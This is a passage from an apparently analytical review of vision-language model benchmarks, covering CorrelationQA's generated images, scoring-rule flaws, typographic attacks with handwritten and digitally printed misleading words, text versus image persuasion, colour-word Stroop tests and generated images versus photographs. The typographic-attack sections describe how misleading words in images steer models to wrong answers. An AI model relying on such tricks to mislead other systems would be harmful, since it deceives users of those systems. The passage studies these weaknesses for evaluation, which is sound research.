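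Park and colleagues removed 17% of their 10,186 candidate pictures, leaving 8,444. In a manual audit, they found minor distortions, such as odd anatomy, in 9% of the pictures, problems with lighting or texture in 4%, and severe faults, such as unreadable scenes, in 2%. They excluded or flagged the severe cases. They say they also checked whether the pictures agreed with the text, but they give no rate for this. That rate would be the most useful one for CorrelationQA, because a flawless picture of the wrong animal would pass a check for distortions.

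Park and colleagues also tested whether the pictures' artificial style affected their results, using 1,000 photographs with similar captions. One measure of how well a model's ranking of actions matches the human ranking changed by no more than 0.01. This is limited evidence that style doesn't matter, because that measure was between 0.93 and 0.95 for all six models, and Park and colleagues themselves criticise it for hiding large failures. When models had to order two actions for the same picture, they were right only 53% to 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The check on photographs doesn't include this more sensitive measure.

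About half of the pictures came from Stable Diffusion v1.5 and the rest from DALL-E 3. The distributions of human ratings for the two halves differed by up to 15.7 percentage points, but models did poorly at ordering actions on both, with accuracies of 55% to 60% on one half and 55% to 57% on the other. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on a single generator, although Park and colleagues acknowledge that the generators may differ in the situations and people they depict.

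### Replies that the software misjudges

CorrelationQA's rule on short forms sensibly accepts "Lakers" for "Los Angeles Lakers", but it causes trouble when the correct answer is "Grizzly Bear" and the image shows a polar bear. If the model replies "Bear", the rule could accept this as a short form of "Grizzly Bear". But "Bear" is also a short form of "Polar Bear", so the model may only have named what it saw. If so, accepting the reply would make it look as though the image had not misled the model. The reply "Brown bear" would be marked wrong, even though the question asks for a species and grizzlies belong to the brown bear species.

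One of the sample questions that Han and colleagues gave GPT-4 has a similar weakness. It asks for the last name of an American novelist whose first name is Hillary, and the listed answer is "Hillary Waugh". A model that replied "Hillary" would only be repeating a name from the question, but its reply would also be part of the correct answer. Han and colleagues don't explain how they decided what counts as a short form, so the number of such cases is unknown.

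Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem but can have others. ContraSense's software looks for a free-standing letter from A to E in the reply and records option A if it finds none, so a model that refuses to answer gets a point whenever A is right. A reply that begins "A green tiger" may also count as option A, because the article is a free-standing letter. The benchmark's designers found that most models chose A too often and suggest that the format of questions in the training data may cause such preferences, but their scoring rule could account for part of the excess.

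### Which way bad pictures push the score

Bad pictures have opposite effects in the two kinds of test. For a test with misleading pictures, let r be the share of spurious pictures that the model recognises and h the share of its correct answers that a recognised picture overturns. If an unrecognised picture has no effect, then

A_s = A_0 × (1 − r × h)

where A_0 is the text-only accuracy and A_s the accuracy with spurious images, as before. Take a model with a text-only accuracy of 0.80 that abandons half of its correct answers when it recognises the picture. If it recognises every picture, it scores 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40. If only 60% of the pictures are recognisable, it scores 0.80 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.56. The measured harm shrinks from 0.40 to 0.24, and the model looks more robust than it is.

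In a perception test, the correct answer is supposed to be in the picture. Let a be the model's accuracy when the picture shows its label and b its accuracy when the picture doesn't:

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Here r is the share of pictures that show their label, a is the model's accuracy on those pictures, and b is its measured accuracy on the rest. If r is 0.6, a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, the overall measured accuracy is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.62. If every picture showed its label, it would be 0.90. The model appears to hallucinate in 38% of cases when the true figure is 10%, because its accurate descriptions of most of the mislabelled pictures are scored as wrong.

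The first formula may explain the low accuracy drops in art and history. If factual pictures are recognisable as rarely as spurious ones, the help they give shrinks by the same factor r, and so does the whole accuracy drop. The models' knowledge of these subjects is a weaker explanation, because it can't account for why the same models, on the same questions, mostly resisted the pictures but were misled by printed labels.

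For art, the generated pictures produced only a sixth of the drop that printed words did, while for animals they produced 86% of it. A printed word may be more misleading than even a good picture, so this doesn't show that five out of six art pictures were unrecognisable. Still, the contrast with animals suggests that most of the art and history pictures conveyed their answers poorly. The small drops in these categories are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

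Bad pictures can also put models in the wrong order, because a model with good vision recognises more of them. Suppose two models both have a text-only accuracy of 0.80. One recognises 90% of the pictures and abandons 40% of its correct answers on those, so it scores 0.51. The other recognises 50% and abandons 60% of its correct answers on those, so it scores 0.56. The second model scores higher even though it is more easily misled by the pictures it recognises.

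The formula leaves out some effects on accuracy. Experiments by Cai and colleagues showed that irrelevant pictures also reduce it somewhat, so the real score with unrecognisable pictures would be a little below 0.56. A generator that writes the wrong answer into the picture would lower the score further. But r would be easy to estimate. A person could try to name 200 randomly chosen pictures without seeing the questions, which would give r to within about 7 percentage points, and the tested model could name the same pictures to give its own value of r. Dividing the measured harm by r would then roughly correct it. In the example above, 0.24 divided by 0.6 gives the true figure of 0.40.

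## Comparisons of rendered words with handwriting and plain text

Printing the wrong answer as a word avoids the problem of unrecognisable pictures, but it also changes what the test measures. The word "giraffe" on a white square can mislead a model only if the model reads it and treats it as evidence about the striped equine in the question. Because the image contains no animal, errors on such items are poor evidence of how well a model recognises objects. Correct answers are ambiguous too, since the model may have distrusted the word or failed to read it.

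Current models can nearly always read sharp print. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash et al., 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 300 images in which two phrases overlap, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. When simply asked to transcribe the text, the models got the outlined phrase exactly right in 80.3% to 98.7% of images. They never got the shaded phrase right, and detailed instructions for finding it raised the rate to 1% at most, although people managed 96.3%. When the researchers shrank the images until the outlines disappeared, the models read the shaded phrase almost every time. CorrelationQA's rendered-text items show black letters on a white square, which are about as easy to read as text can be, so with a current model they would mostly test how much it trusts written words.

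In a typographic attack, the misleading word appears in a picture of a real object, and the model has to say what the object is. If a photograph shows a clock beside a note that reads "taxi", the model can check the word against the visible clock. The zebra item shows only the word "giraffe" on a white square, so the model can check the word only against the description in the question and what it knows about zebras.

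Early test sets mostly used software to add the words. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) added wrong answers to images from existing datasets, and its largest version has 20,000 images. The tasks were naming objects, identifying attributes such as colour, counting and common-sense reasoning. Models lost an average of 42.07 points of accuracy, or 13.90 with more informative prompts. The team had first compared several styles of lettering and kept the most misleading, so the 42.07-point loss is closer to a worst case than a typical one. The results do not show whether handwriting in a real scene would have the same effect.

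### Handwritten notes and their digital copies

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) directly compared rendered words with handwriting. Nine people used their phones to photograph objects at home, in shops and on the street, each object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word written on it. The dataset, also called SCAM, has 1,162 photographs with 660 different object labels and 206 words or short phrases.

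The researchers then made two altered copies of every photograph. In the NoSCAM copy, a patch in the note's colour covers the word. The SynthSCAM copy adds the same word on top of the patch, in a standard digital typeface and the colour of the original ink. The object, lighting and camera angle are the same in all three versions, so a difference in results between SCAM and SynthSCAM must come from the form of the word or from small details that the patch hides, such as creases in the paper.

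Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 CLIP-type models, which score how well an image matches a caption instead of writing answers. The researchers gave each model two options, the object's name and the word on the note, and took the better match as its answer. They also tested generative models, the kind this report has so far called vision-language models. Their text mentions eleven of these, but their results cover twelve. They prompted these models with "What entity is depicted in the image?", followed by the same two options and an instruction to reply with a letter only.

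Random guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, so a model that scores well below that must be following the word on the note. The two-option format may also inflate the effect, because the word on the note, such as "taxi", is one of the permitted answers, and the model can't reply that the picture shows a clock with a note beside it.

Some of the results for generative models were as follows.

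| Model | Accuracy with the word covered | Drop with handwriting (points) | Drop with digital print (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 11.1 | 12.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 99.0% | 14.1 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 98.9% | 40.9 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 47.1 | 34.3 |

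Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital attacks closely mirror handwritten ones and can reliably substitute for them. The results for the twelve generative models support this, with an average drop of 26.6 points for handwriting and 24.2 for digital print. The results for the CLIP-type models support it less well, with drops of about 26 points for handwriting and 36 for digital print. A researcher who tested these models only on digital words would therefore overstate the harm from handwriting by more than a third.

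Two forms of a word can also have similar average effects while misleading models on different photographs. Westerhoff and colleagues counted how many photographs misled each model in only one form, in both or in neither, and averaged the counts over models. For CLIP-type models, they included only those that scored above 90% with the word covered.

| The word misled the model | CLIP-type models | Generative models |
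|---|---|---|
| In both forms | 341 | 201 |
| Only in digital print | 154 | 96 |
| Only in handwriting | 18 | 124 |
| In neither form | 648 | 741 |

For CLIP-type models, digital print misled in nearly every case where handwriting did (341 of 359) and in another 154 cases where handwriting didn't. For generative models, 421 photographs misled the models in at least one form, but fewer than half of those did so in both. Another 124 misled them only in handwriting and 96 only in digital print. The totals for handwriting (325) and digital print (297) are close only because these two groups are similar in size. Testing with digital copies therefore shows fairly well how often generative models fail as a group, but it doesn't reliably predict which photographs will mislead them.

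It can also be a poor guide to a single model. Gemma 3 12B lost 13 points more with handwriting than with print. GPT-4o lost nearly twice as much with print as with handwriting, although the difference is only about 26 photographs. (Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B have the same digital score, 64.80%, so one of the two may be a copying error.) Some of the mismatch between photographs must also be chance, since a model that gives two answers nearly equal probability may switch between them after any small change to the image. Testing a second handwritten note for each object would show how much of the mismatch is chance.

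Legibility probably explains the results for CLIP-type models. Handwriting is harder to read than print even for strong systems. In *METATR* (2026), a benchmark of text recognition in documents, Gemini 3 Pro got 17.6% of characters wrong in printed documents and 28.5% in handwritten ones. But handwriting misled generative models on an average of 124 photographs where they had resisted print, which would be rare if legibility were the only factor. Gemma 3 12B also did badly on two older collections of handwritten attacks, scoring 44.6% and 50.5%, so its trouble with handwriting is probably not limited to SCAM's photographs.

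Some of the models that seem robust may be unable to read. One CLIP-type model scored 89.2% with the word covered, 90.8% with handwriting and 91.5% with print. Scores also varied little for several other models trained on relatively small datasets, and these models lower the average drops for the whole group.

The LLaVA models all use the same vision encoder, which lost 65 points with handwriting when tested by itself. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.6 lost about 40 points, and the 34-billion version lost 14. Each language model receives the same information about the note, so the largest one apparently reads the word but gives it less weight, though it may differ from the others in more than size. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the prompt made little difference.

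Later researchers have relied on the claim that the two forms match. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites it as a reason for testing with physical stickers. SCAM is weak support for that choice because it includes only handwritten text and digital overlays, not printed stickers in real rooms.

### The same passage as text and as an image

To find out whether words gain influence from being in an image, researchers have to give models the same words as plain text. Lee and colleagues did this with passages that contradicted an answer the model had given consistently. Lee and colleagues also published the difference between the two rates in percentage points, D, which together with the normalised gap reported earlier, G, determines the rates themselves:

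rate with image + rate with text = 100 × D / G

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ConflictQA, D is 32.0 and G is 42.86, so the rates add up to 74.7%. Since they differ by 32.0 points, they are 53.3% and 21.3%. The same calculation gives the following shares of questions on which other models adopted the passage's answer.

| Model | ConflictQA, image | ConflictQA, text | NQ-Swap, image | NQ-Swap, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
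| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 30% | 34% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 54% | 22% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89% | 82% | 73% | 68% |
| InternVL3-38B | 88% | 88% | 71% | 60% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 80% | 89% | 47% | 57% |

InternVL3-38B has almost no gap on ConflictQA because it accepted nearly every passage in either form. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the largest gap but was much harder to persuade, especially with plain text, so a small gap does not indicate resistance. The gap also depends on the passages. On NQ-Swap, which uses real texts with only the answer replaced, GPT-4o followed plain text more often than images.

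Accepting a passage wasn't always a mistake, because Lee and colleagues chose whichever passage contradicted the model's own answer, and when that answer was wrong, the passage was right. Unlike CorrelationQA's error rates, their rates therefore measure how often a model trusted the passage. They are also hard to compare between models, because each model was tested on the questions it had answered consistently (1,198 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ConflictQA and 2,695 for GPT-5.4).

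In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave models two false passages at once, one as text and one as an image, each supporting a different answer. Many open models tended to follow whichever passage came last. Reversing the order reversed the overall preference of 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and 6 on NQ-Swap. In both orders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the image and the LLaVA models favoured the text.

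The software that prepares the image can have a similar effect. When Lee and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL divide images as LLaVA does, into views of 336 by 336 pixels, its gap on NQ-Swap fell from 9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. The reverse change barely affected LLaVA. A model may therefore seem to give images less weight partly because it reads them poorly, though this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

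van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, controlled for reading. They asked 15 models to transcribe questions from images and kept only the questions whose letters and digits a model transcribed perfectly. The model then answered each of these as plain text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer all three times on 90.7% of questions, and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny did so on 6.6%. The low figures exaggerate the effect of form, because a model that can't solve a problem and makes a different guess each time also counts as inconsistent.

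On MMLU exam questions that it had read correctly, GPT-4o mini scored 84.4% with plain text and 77.0% with images. GPT-5-mini lost only 1.5 points, while Phi-3.5, a small model, fell from 61.1% to 32.5%. Models can evidently read a sentence in an image correctly and still use it less well than the same sentence in plain text. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) attributes a similar gap mainly to weak perception of the text. Both explanations could be true if models read less carefully when they have to do more than transcribe.

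These results are compatible with Lee and colleagues'. One study found that models mostly do better with plain text, and the other found that some are more easily persuaded by images, but solving a problem and accepting a claim are different tasks. A model can reason less well about a passage rendered as an image and still be more likely to accept its claims.

### Colour words in the wrong colour

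Rendered text can also test a model's vision if the question is about how the letters look. Psychologists have long used the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as "red" printed in blue and have to name the ink colour. The conflicting word makes them slower and less accurate.

In *What Color Is the Text?*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested vision-language models with 59 colour names, including unusual ones such as denim and bronze. Each image shows one colour name printed in another colour on a white background. In the standard version, the prompt is "What color is the text?" In the embedded version, the same question appears in black inside the image, and the model is prompted to answer it. The test has 200 hard pairs of fairly similar colours and 200 easy pairs of more distinct ones. The main error measure is how often a model answers with the printed word.

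| Model | Question in the prompt, hard pairs | Question in the image, hard pairs | Question in the image, easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 47.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 51.0% | 44.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.0% | 78.5% | 45.0% |
| Qianfan-VL-8B | 11.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |

Moving the question into the image made every model in the table repeat the word more often on hard pairs. Covering a quarter of the word reduced the rate, to between 17.5% and 24.5% for GPT-4o depending on the kind of mask. This suggests that the models were responding to the word's meaning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that text in an image can override what the image shows.

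The difference between easy and hard pairs complicates that conclusion for commercial models. GPT-4o repeated the word in 47.0% of hard cases but only 8.0% of easy ones. When a shade is hard to name, a model may repeat the printed word, and this is more likely when the word is nearly right. Qianfan-VL-8B repeated the word about equally often with both kinds of pair, so uncertainty about the shade is a weaker explanation for its results.

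The long list of colours also makes accuracy hard to interpret. On hard pairs in the embedded version, GPT-4o named the exact colour 7.5% of the time when the word conflicted with it and 6.5% of the time when the word was neutral, such as "clock". The conflicting word therefore changed which wrong answers it gave but did not lower its accuracy. Because of this difficulty, Zhao and colleagues also sorted the 59 colours into 11 basic families. This raised accuracy from 6.3% to 38.4%, and models still gave the word's colour in 21.6% of cases. The 21.6% figure is hard to reconcile with the rates for individual models, which average about 44% over easy and hard pairs.

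Their best evidence comes from images whose colour a model had named correctly when the question was in the prompt. When the question was moved into the image, the models answered with the word in 51.9% of these cases. The 95% confidence interval is wide (35.4% to 66.8%) because few images qualified, between 14 and 23 for each model and difficulty level. The models could name these colours, so inability doesn't explain the errors. But the embedded prompt also tells the model to look for text in the picture and act on it, which may encourage reading.

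Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, avoided the naming problem by using only ten basic colours. When the word and ink disagreed, CLIP identified the word in 97.8% of images but the ink colour in only about 20%. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) had earlier reported a similar figure for ink colour, 16.7%. When Teker and colleagues scrambled the letters into a nonsense word, about 78% of CLIP's answers matched the ink. CLIP can therefore detect the colour, and the interference comes mainly from the word's meaning.

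The size of the Stroop effect in generative models depends heavily on the prompt. When asked for the ink colour of the text, Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly for 60.0% of images in which the word named a different colour from its ink. Adding an instruction to ignore the word reduced this to 31.1%, possibly because it drew attention to the word. Across other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%, so a Stroop score from a single prompt is weak evidence of how strongly a model relies on text over other visual information.

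### What printed words can stand in for

Rendered text is a reasonable substitute for the clean print in screenshots, scanned documents and labels when testing whether a model will accept a written claim. Its appearance can still affect the result. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026), recolouring a few emotional words changed how models judged the sentiment of a text. Van Sprang and colleagues found that colour and resolution affected accuracy even when models had read the text correctly, but font did not. CorrelationQA uses a single style of black lettering, so it can't measure these effects.

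Results with digital print are fairly close to those with handwriting when averaged over a group of generative models, but may differ greatly for any one model. They are a poor guide to results with plain text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the answer in a passage 32 points more often when the passage was shown as an image than when it was given as text. CorrelationQA has no condition in which the word "giraffe" appears in the prompt as plain text. Adding one would show whether the harm comes from the suggestion alone or from presenting it in an image.

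Printed words are a poor substitute for pictures, because a picture of a giraffe misleads only a model that recognises the animal. If the two kinds of result are pooled, a model's rank can depend on the proportion of each. In CorrelationQA, GPT-4V's accuracy drop was 0.32 with generated images and 0.27 with rendered text, while that of Idefics, an open model, was 0.18 and 0.56. In a pooled average, Idefics would have the larger drop only if more than about a third of the images were printed words.

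## Comparisons of generated images with photographs

Generated images replace the photographs that users might attach. To find out how good a substitute they are, researchers can run the same test with both kinds of image and compare the scores. The two sets must show similar scenes. If giraffes are half hidden by trees in the photographs but fill the frame in the generated images, a difference in scores may come from how visible the giraffes are rather than from whether the images are generated.

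Researchers who study the detection of AI-made images face the same problem, because a detector could separate generated images from photographs by subject matter instead of by traces of the generator. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors, therefore bases every prompt on a particular photograph. A vision-language model described the photograph, and a language model turned the description into a prompt, under instructions to keep the objects, their number and any visible text and to invent nothing.

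Tests comparing vision-language models on generated images and photographs use anything from pictures rebuilt in this way to sets of pictures that share only a broad theme. Models do worse on generated images in some tests and on photographs in others.

### Photographs rebuilt from captions

In the closest match, *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024) generated copies of the photographs in two hallucination benchmarks, POPE and AMBER. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about which objects are present. AMBER also has questions about attributes and relations, and a task in which the model describes the picture.

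GPT-4V first wrote a caption for each photograph. These captions contained mistakes and were often too long for the image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5, so GPT-3.5 shortened and corrected them using human annotations. Stable Diffusion then generated several candidate images from each caption. A segmentation program outlined the objects in every candidate, and Gao and colleagues discarded candidates with missing or extra objects. From the rest, they chose images that were close to the photograph on DreamSim, a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity, and whose CLIP features matched the annotations.

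All five models did worse on the copies. These are the accuracies on the version of POPE in which the absent objects are random:

| Model | Photographs | Generated images | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 90.0% | 84.4% | −5.6 |
| Qwen-VL | 86.1% | 78.4% | −7.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 70.0% | 66.7% | −3.3 |
| LLaVA (first version) | 62.5% | 60.1% | −2.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 60.2% | 58.9% | −1.3 |

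Gao and colleagues describe this as more hallucination, but the errors of the two best models are mostly of another kind. Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent. A model's accuracy and its share of "yes" answers are therefore enough to work out both of its error rates:

present objects it finds = accuracy + share of "yes" − 0.5

absent objects it reports = share of "yes" − accuracy + 0.5

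LLaVA-1.5 found 91.2% of the present objects in the photographs and 79.5% in the generated images. It wrongly reported 11.2% of the absent objects with photographs and 10.8% with generated images, so false reports didn't increase. Qwen-VL found 74.1% of the present objects in the photographs and 59.5% in the generated images, while its false reports rose only from 2.0% to 2.7%. Nearly all of the loss comes from missed objects. The generator may have drawn some objects badly, or left them out without the filter detecting it. For example, a segmentation program may label a smudge in the background as a fork even though it doesn't look like one.

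The descriptions are better evidence that the models invent objects. The share of objects in LLaVA-1.5's AMBER descriptions that were not in the picture rose from 7.2% with photographs to 12.1% with generated images, and Qwen-VL's rose from 6.8% to 10.0%. The other models' rates also rose, though mPLUG-Owl's went only from 22.1% to 22.2%. The answer key still describes the original photograph, so if the generator added a chair and the model mentioned it, the chair would count as an invention.

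Invented objects tended to come early in descriptions of photographs but were spread fairly evenly through descriptions of generated images. Gao and colleagues conclude that longer descriptions widen the gap. It grew for Qwen-VL, from 6.7 points with brief captions to 8.5 with detailed ones, but shrank for mPLUG-Owl, from 2.8 to 0.4.

In one part of AMBER, Qwen-VL's accuracy rose from 82.5% on photographs to 87.4% on generated images. Every question in that part is about an absent object, so the right answer is always "no", and generated images had made Qwen-VL say "no" more often. On the same questions, the accuracy of MiniGPT-4's 13-billion-parameter version fell from 82.8% to 60.2%.

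Gao and colleagues trace the gap to the projector, which links the vision encoder to the language model. They compared two versions of MiniGPT-4, one of which has a Q-former, a small network that condenses the image into a fixed number of vectors. In the version without it, a photograph and its generated copy were closer together in the language model's input, and the difference in hallucination was smaller. The projector also affected the gap in LLaVA, which was 4.35 points with a projector of several layers and 6.41 with a single layer. In their account, the two pictures start out with similar features, and a projector trained on photographs makes those features less similar.

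The account is plausible, but the versions also used different language models (Vicuna and Llama 2), which could affect the gap on their own. Training one model twice with only the projector changed would be a cleaner test.

Newer encoders may also behave differently. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) tested which words various encoders associate with generated pictures. CLIP, which the LLaVA models use, matched the pictures with words for their content, such as "portrait". Encoders trained on recent web data, including MetaCLIP 2, matched them with "AI generated", presumably because many captions now contain the phrase. A current model may therefore receive information about a picture's origin that the 2023 models lacked, but it is unclear whether this makes it hallucinate more or less.

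### Different pictures of the same thing

Han and colleagues made a looser comparison by looking up CorrelationQA's answers in a search engine, which keeps the subject the same and lets everything else vary. As before, the factual accuracies are the sum of the other two columns.

| Model | Images | Factual | Spurious | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | Generated | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-VL | Search engine | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
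| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Generated | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Search engine | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

The pictures from the web misled both models slightly more than the generated images did. Han and colleagues suggest that this is because a search result may contain things besides the answer. Those things could make a picture either more or less misleading. Extra objects should weaken the suggestion of a giraffe, but a search for *My Fair Lady* may well return a poster with the title on it, and printed words misled these models far more than drawings did.

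Han and colleagues conclude that their findings carry over to real images. This roughly holds for these two models, but they are weak evidence for a general claim because both date from 2023 and pictures of any kind hardly affected one of them. The other comparisons in this section test perception or knowledge without using pictures of wrong answers, so they are only indirect evidence about tests like CorrelationQA.

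*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) made a more careful comparison of the same kind. The benchmark covers everyday culture in 16 regions. A model might see a picture of a dish and have to choose which of four regions it belongs to. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated all 4,916 pictures. To check them, Tan and colleagues compared three pictures for each of 100 facts: one from that generator, one from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash Image, and one photograph that people had picked from web searches.

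| Model | Photographs | Newer generator | Older generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83% | 81% | 63% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 78% | 76% | 55% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 68% | 67% | 47% |
| Average | 76.3% | 74.7% | 55.0% |

Every column uses the same facts and models, so the differences must come from the images. Images from the older generator lowered scores by 21.3 points on average, and those from the newer one lowered them by 1.7. This is the clearest evidence that results from one generator may not hold for the next, and it suggests that findings based on Stable Diffusion v1.5 are rather dated.

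The 1.7-point figure is less precise than it looks because, with 100 facts, a gap of two points is only two questions. If a dozen answers changed between the photograph and the generated picture, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, the 95% interval would extend about seven points in each direction.

Generated images and photographs may also have helped the models in different ways. Tan and colleagues put the region's name into the generator's prompt, and the region is also the answer to the question. If the generator added a flag or some stereotyped tableware, the question would be easier, which could make up for faults elsewhere in the picture. Pictures do seem to carry such clues. Across twelve models, average accuracy was 52.0% when the question named the item in words and 69.8% when a generated picture replaced the name. Real photographs contain regional clues too,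 but stereotyped generated pictures could easily have passed the human check. Three people judged whether each of 500 generated pictures was a recognisable picture of its subject, and rejected 5.4%.

The photographs weren't typical either. People chose them as the best representations of each item, so they were probably clearer than the photos a tourist would send to a chatbot from a restaurant.

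### Sets with different content

*HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) took its photographs and generated images from different sources and didn't try to match them. The photographs are a random sample from Open Images, a large public collection. The generated images come from online galleries of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion work, where the researchers favoured pictures with many views and good ratings. Annotators then kept the pictures from both sources that were unusual but still easy to understand.

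Some questions have a false premise, such as whether a man's earrings are gold or silver when he isn't wearing any. Others can't be answered from the picture, and the rest depend on a small visual detail. The test set has 217 questions about photographs and 391 about generated images.

Of the 16 models that Wang and colleagues tested without further training, 14 did better on generated images than on photographs. The average advantage was 4.4 points. The mix of questions could produce much of this advantage, so the result may not contradict Gao and colleagues, although it appears to. LLaVA got 30.6% of the visual-detail questions right and only about 2% of the others. If visual-detail questions made up 35% of those about generated images and 21% of those about photographs, which would fit the benchmark's totals, the mix alone would give LLaVA scores of 12.2% and 8.3%. Its actual scores were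 12.3% and 8.2%.

The same assumption also works for a model with the opposite strengths. MiniGPT-4 13B did worse on questions about visual details than on the others, and the assumed mix of questions predicts scores of 17.9% on generated images and 19.5% on photographs. It scored 18.2% and 18.9%, and was one of the two models that did better on photographs. But the mix can't explain all of BLIP2 12B's 10.5-point gap, which is more than three times what the assumption predicts. Still, a reader of HaloQuest can't tell how much of the gap between generated images and photographs comes from the images themselves.

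In *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?*, Mushkani (2025) compared 50 photographs of Montreal streets with 50 street scenes from Stable Diffusion XL. Twelve residents described the scenes on 30 points, such as vegetation, seating and overall impression, and each model's score was its agreement with them. All seven models agreed slightly less with the residents on the generated scenes, and their ranking stayed the same. Some of the generated scenes were idealised plazas with plenty of seating, so the pictures again differed in content as well as source. Each picture had one to three annotators, so the answer key is rather noisy. A later paper, *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), repeats the result for the same 100 pictures, so it isn't independent confirmation.

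*What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) showed models two pictures and asked which objects appeared in both. A video-game engine rendered the scenes in just over half of the examples from three-dimensional models. No text-to-image model was involved, so we can learn little from the results about the faults of diffusion models. The rendered scenes were generally harder than the photographs. They also had stranger contents, such as green marble backgrounds and a rubber duck as big as a remote control.

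The difference was smaller for models that did badly overall, mostly because they had little room to do worse on the rendered examples. PerceptionLM 3B, for instance, got 1% of all examples right.

Ross and colleagues took all their photographs themselves, with their phones, so no model had seen them in training. The photographs still had an advantage over generated images. In the study by Gao and colleagues, some of the advantage of photographs may come from models' familiarity with COCO, the source of POPE's photographs.

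### Why the gap changes direction

The age of the generator clearly matters, as the two versions of Gemini show. But it can't explain why HaloQuest's generated pictures, made in 2023 or earlier, were easier than its photographs. Selection probably mattered more there. The generated pictures were a generator's best work, since they were well rated in galleries and then screened for faults by annotators, while the photographs were a random sample that had passed only the annotators' screening. BLEnD-Vis did nearly the reverse, using hand-picked photographs and unselected generated pictures.

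Gao and colleagues found lower accuracy with generated images, while Han and colleagues found higher accuracy with generated spurious images than with ones from the web. These results seem to conflict, but both would follow if the generated pictures conveyed their content a little less clearly than real ones, because poor pictures lower scores in perception tests and raise them in tests with misleading pictures.

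Whether a model scores higher on generated images or on photographs can also depend on how many of a benchmark's questions have a negative answer, even if it sees both equally well. Qwen-VL was more inclined to say "no" to generated images, which lowered its score on POPE and raised it on the part of AMBER where "no" is always right. Half of HaloQuest's questions have a false premise, and a model more inclined to deny things would also score higher on those.

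For these reasons, the average gap in any one study is hard to apply elsewhere. A designer who wants to know how much generated images distort a particular test has to run that test with photographs.

### What a correlation can hide

Wang and colleagues report a correlation of r = 0.97 between models' scores on HaloQuest's generated images and their scores on its photographs, and they take this to suggest that generated images can be used to measure a model's ability accurately. Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line when each model is plotted by its two scores. For a positive r, that line can have any upward slope and any intercept.

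Suppose three models score 90%, 70% and 50% with photographs, and each scores 20 points lower with generated images. The correlation (r) between the two sets of scores is exactly 1, even though the best model's error rate has tripled from 10% to 30%. The correlation would also be 1 if generated images halved every score.

The results from BLEnD-Vis come close to this. Across its three models, the correlation with the photographs is 0.98 for the older generator and 1.00 for the newer one. Anyone who looked only at r would think the generators about equally good, although one costs 21 points and the other hardly any. (Three models are too few for a serious estimate, but the arithmetic would be the same with thirty.)

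A high correlation can also result from testing very unequal models. HaloQuest's scores run from about 6% to 79%, and against that range a difference of 10 points between two sets of pictures looks small. If the gap varies from model to model independently of ability, then approximately

r = s / √(s² + g²)

where s is the standard deviation of the models' scores and g is the standard deviation of their gaps. In HaloQuest, s is about 22 points and g about 4.6, which gives r = 0.98. Among models whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the same gaps would give r = 0.74. With a standard deviation of 2 points, as might happen among the leading models of a given year, it would be 0.40.

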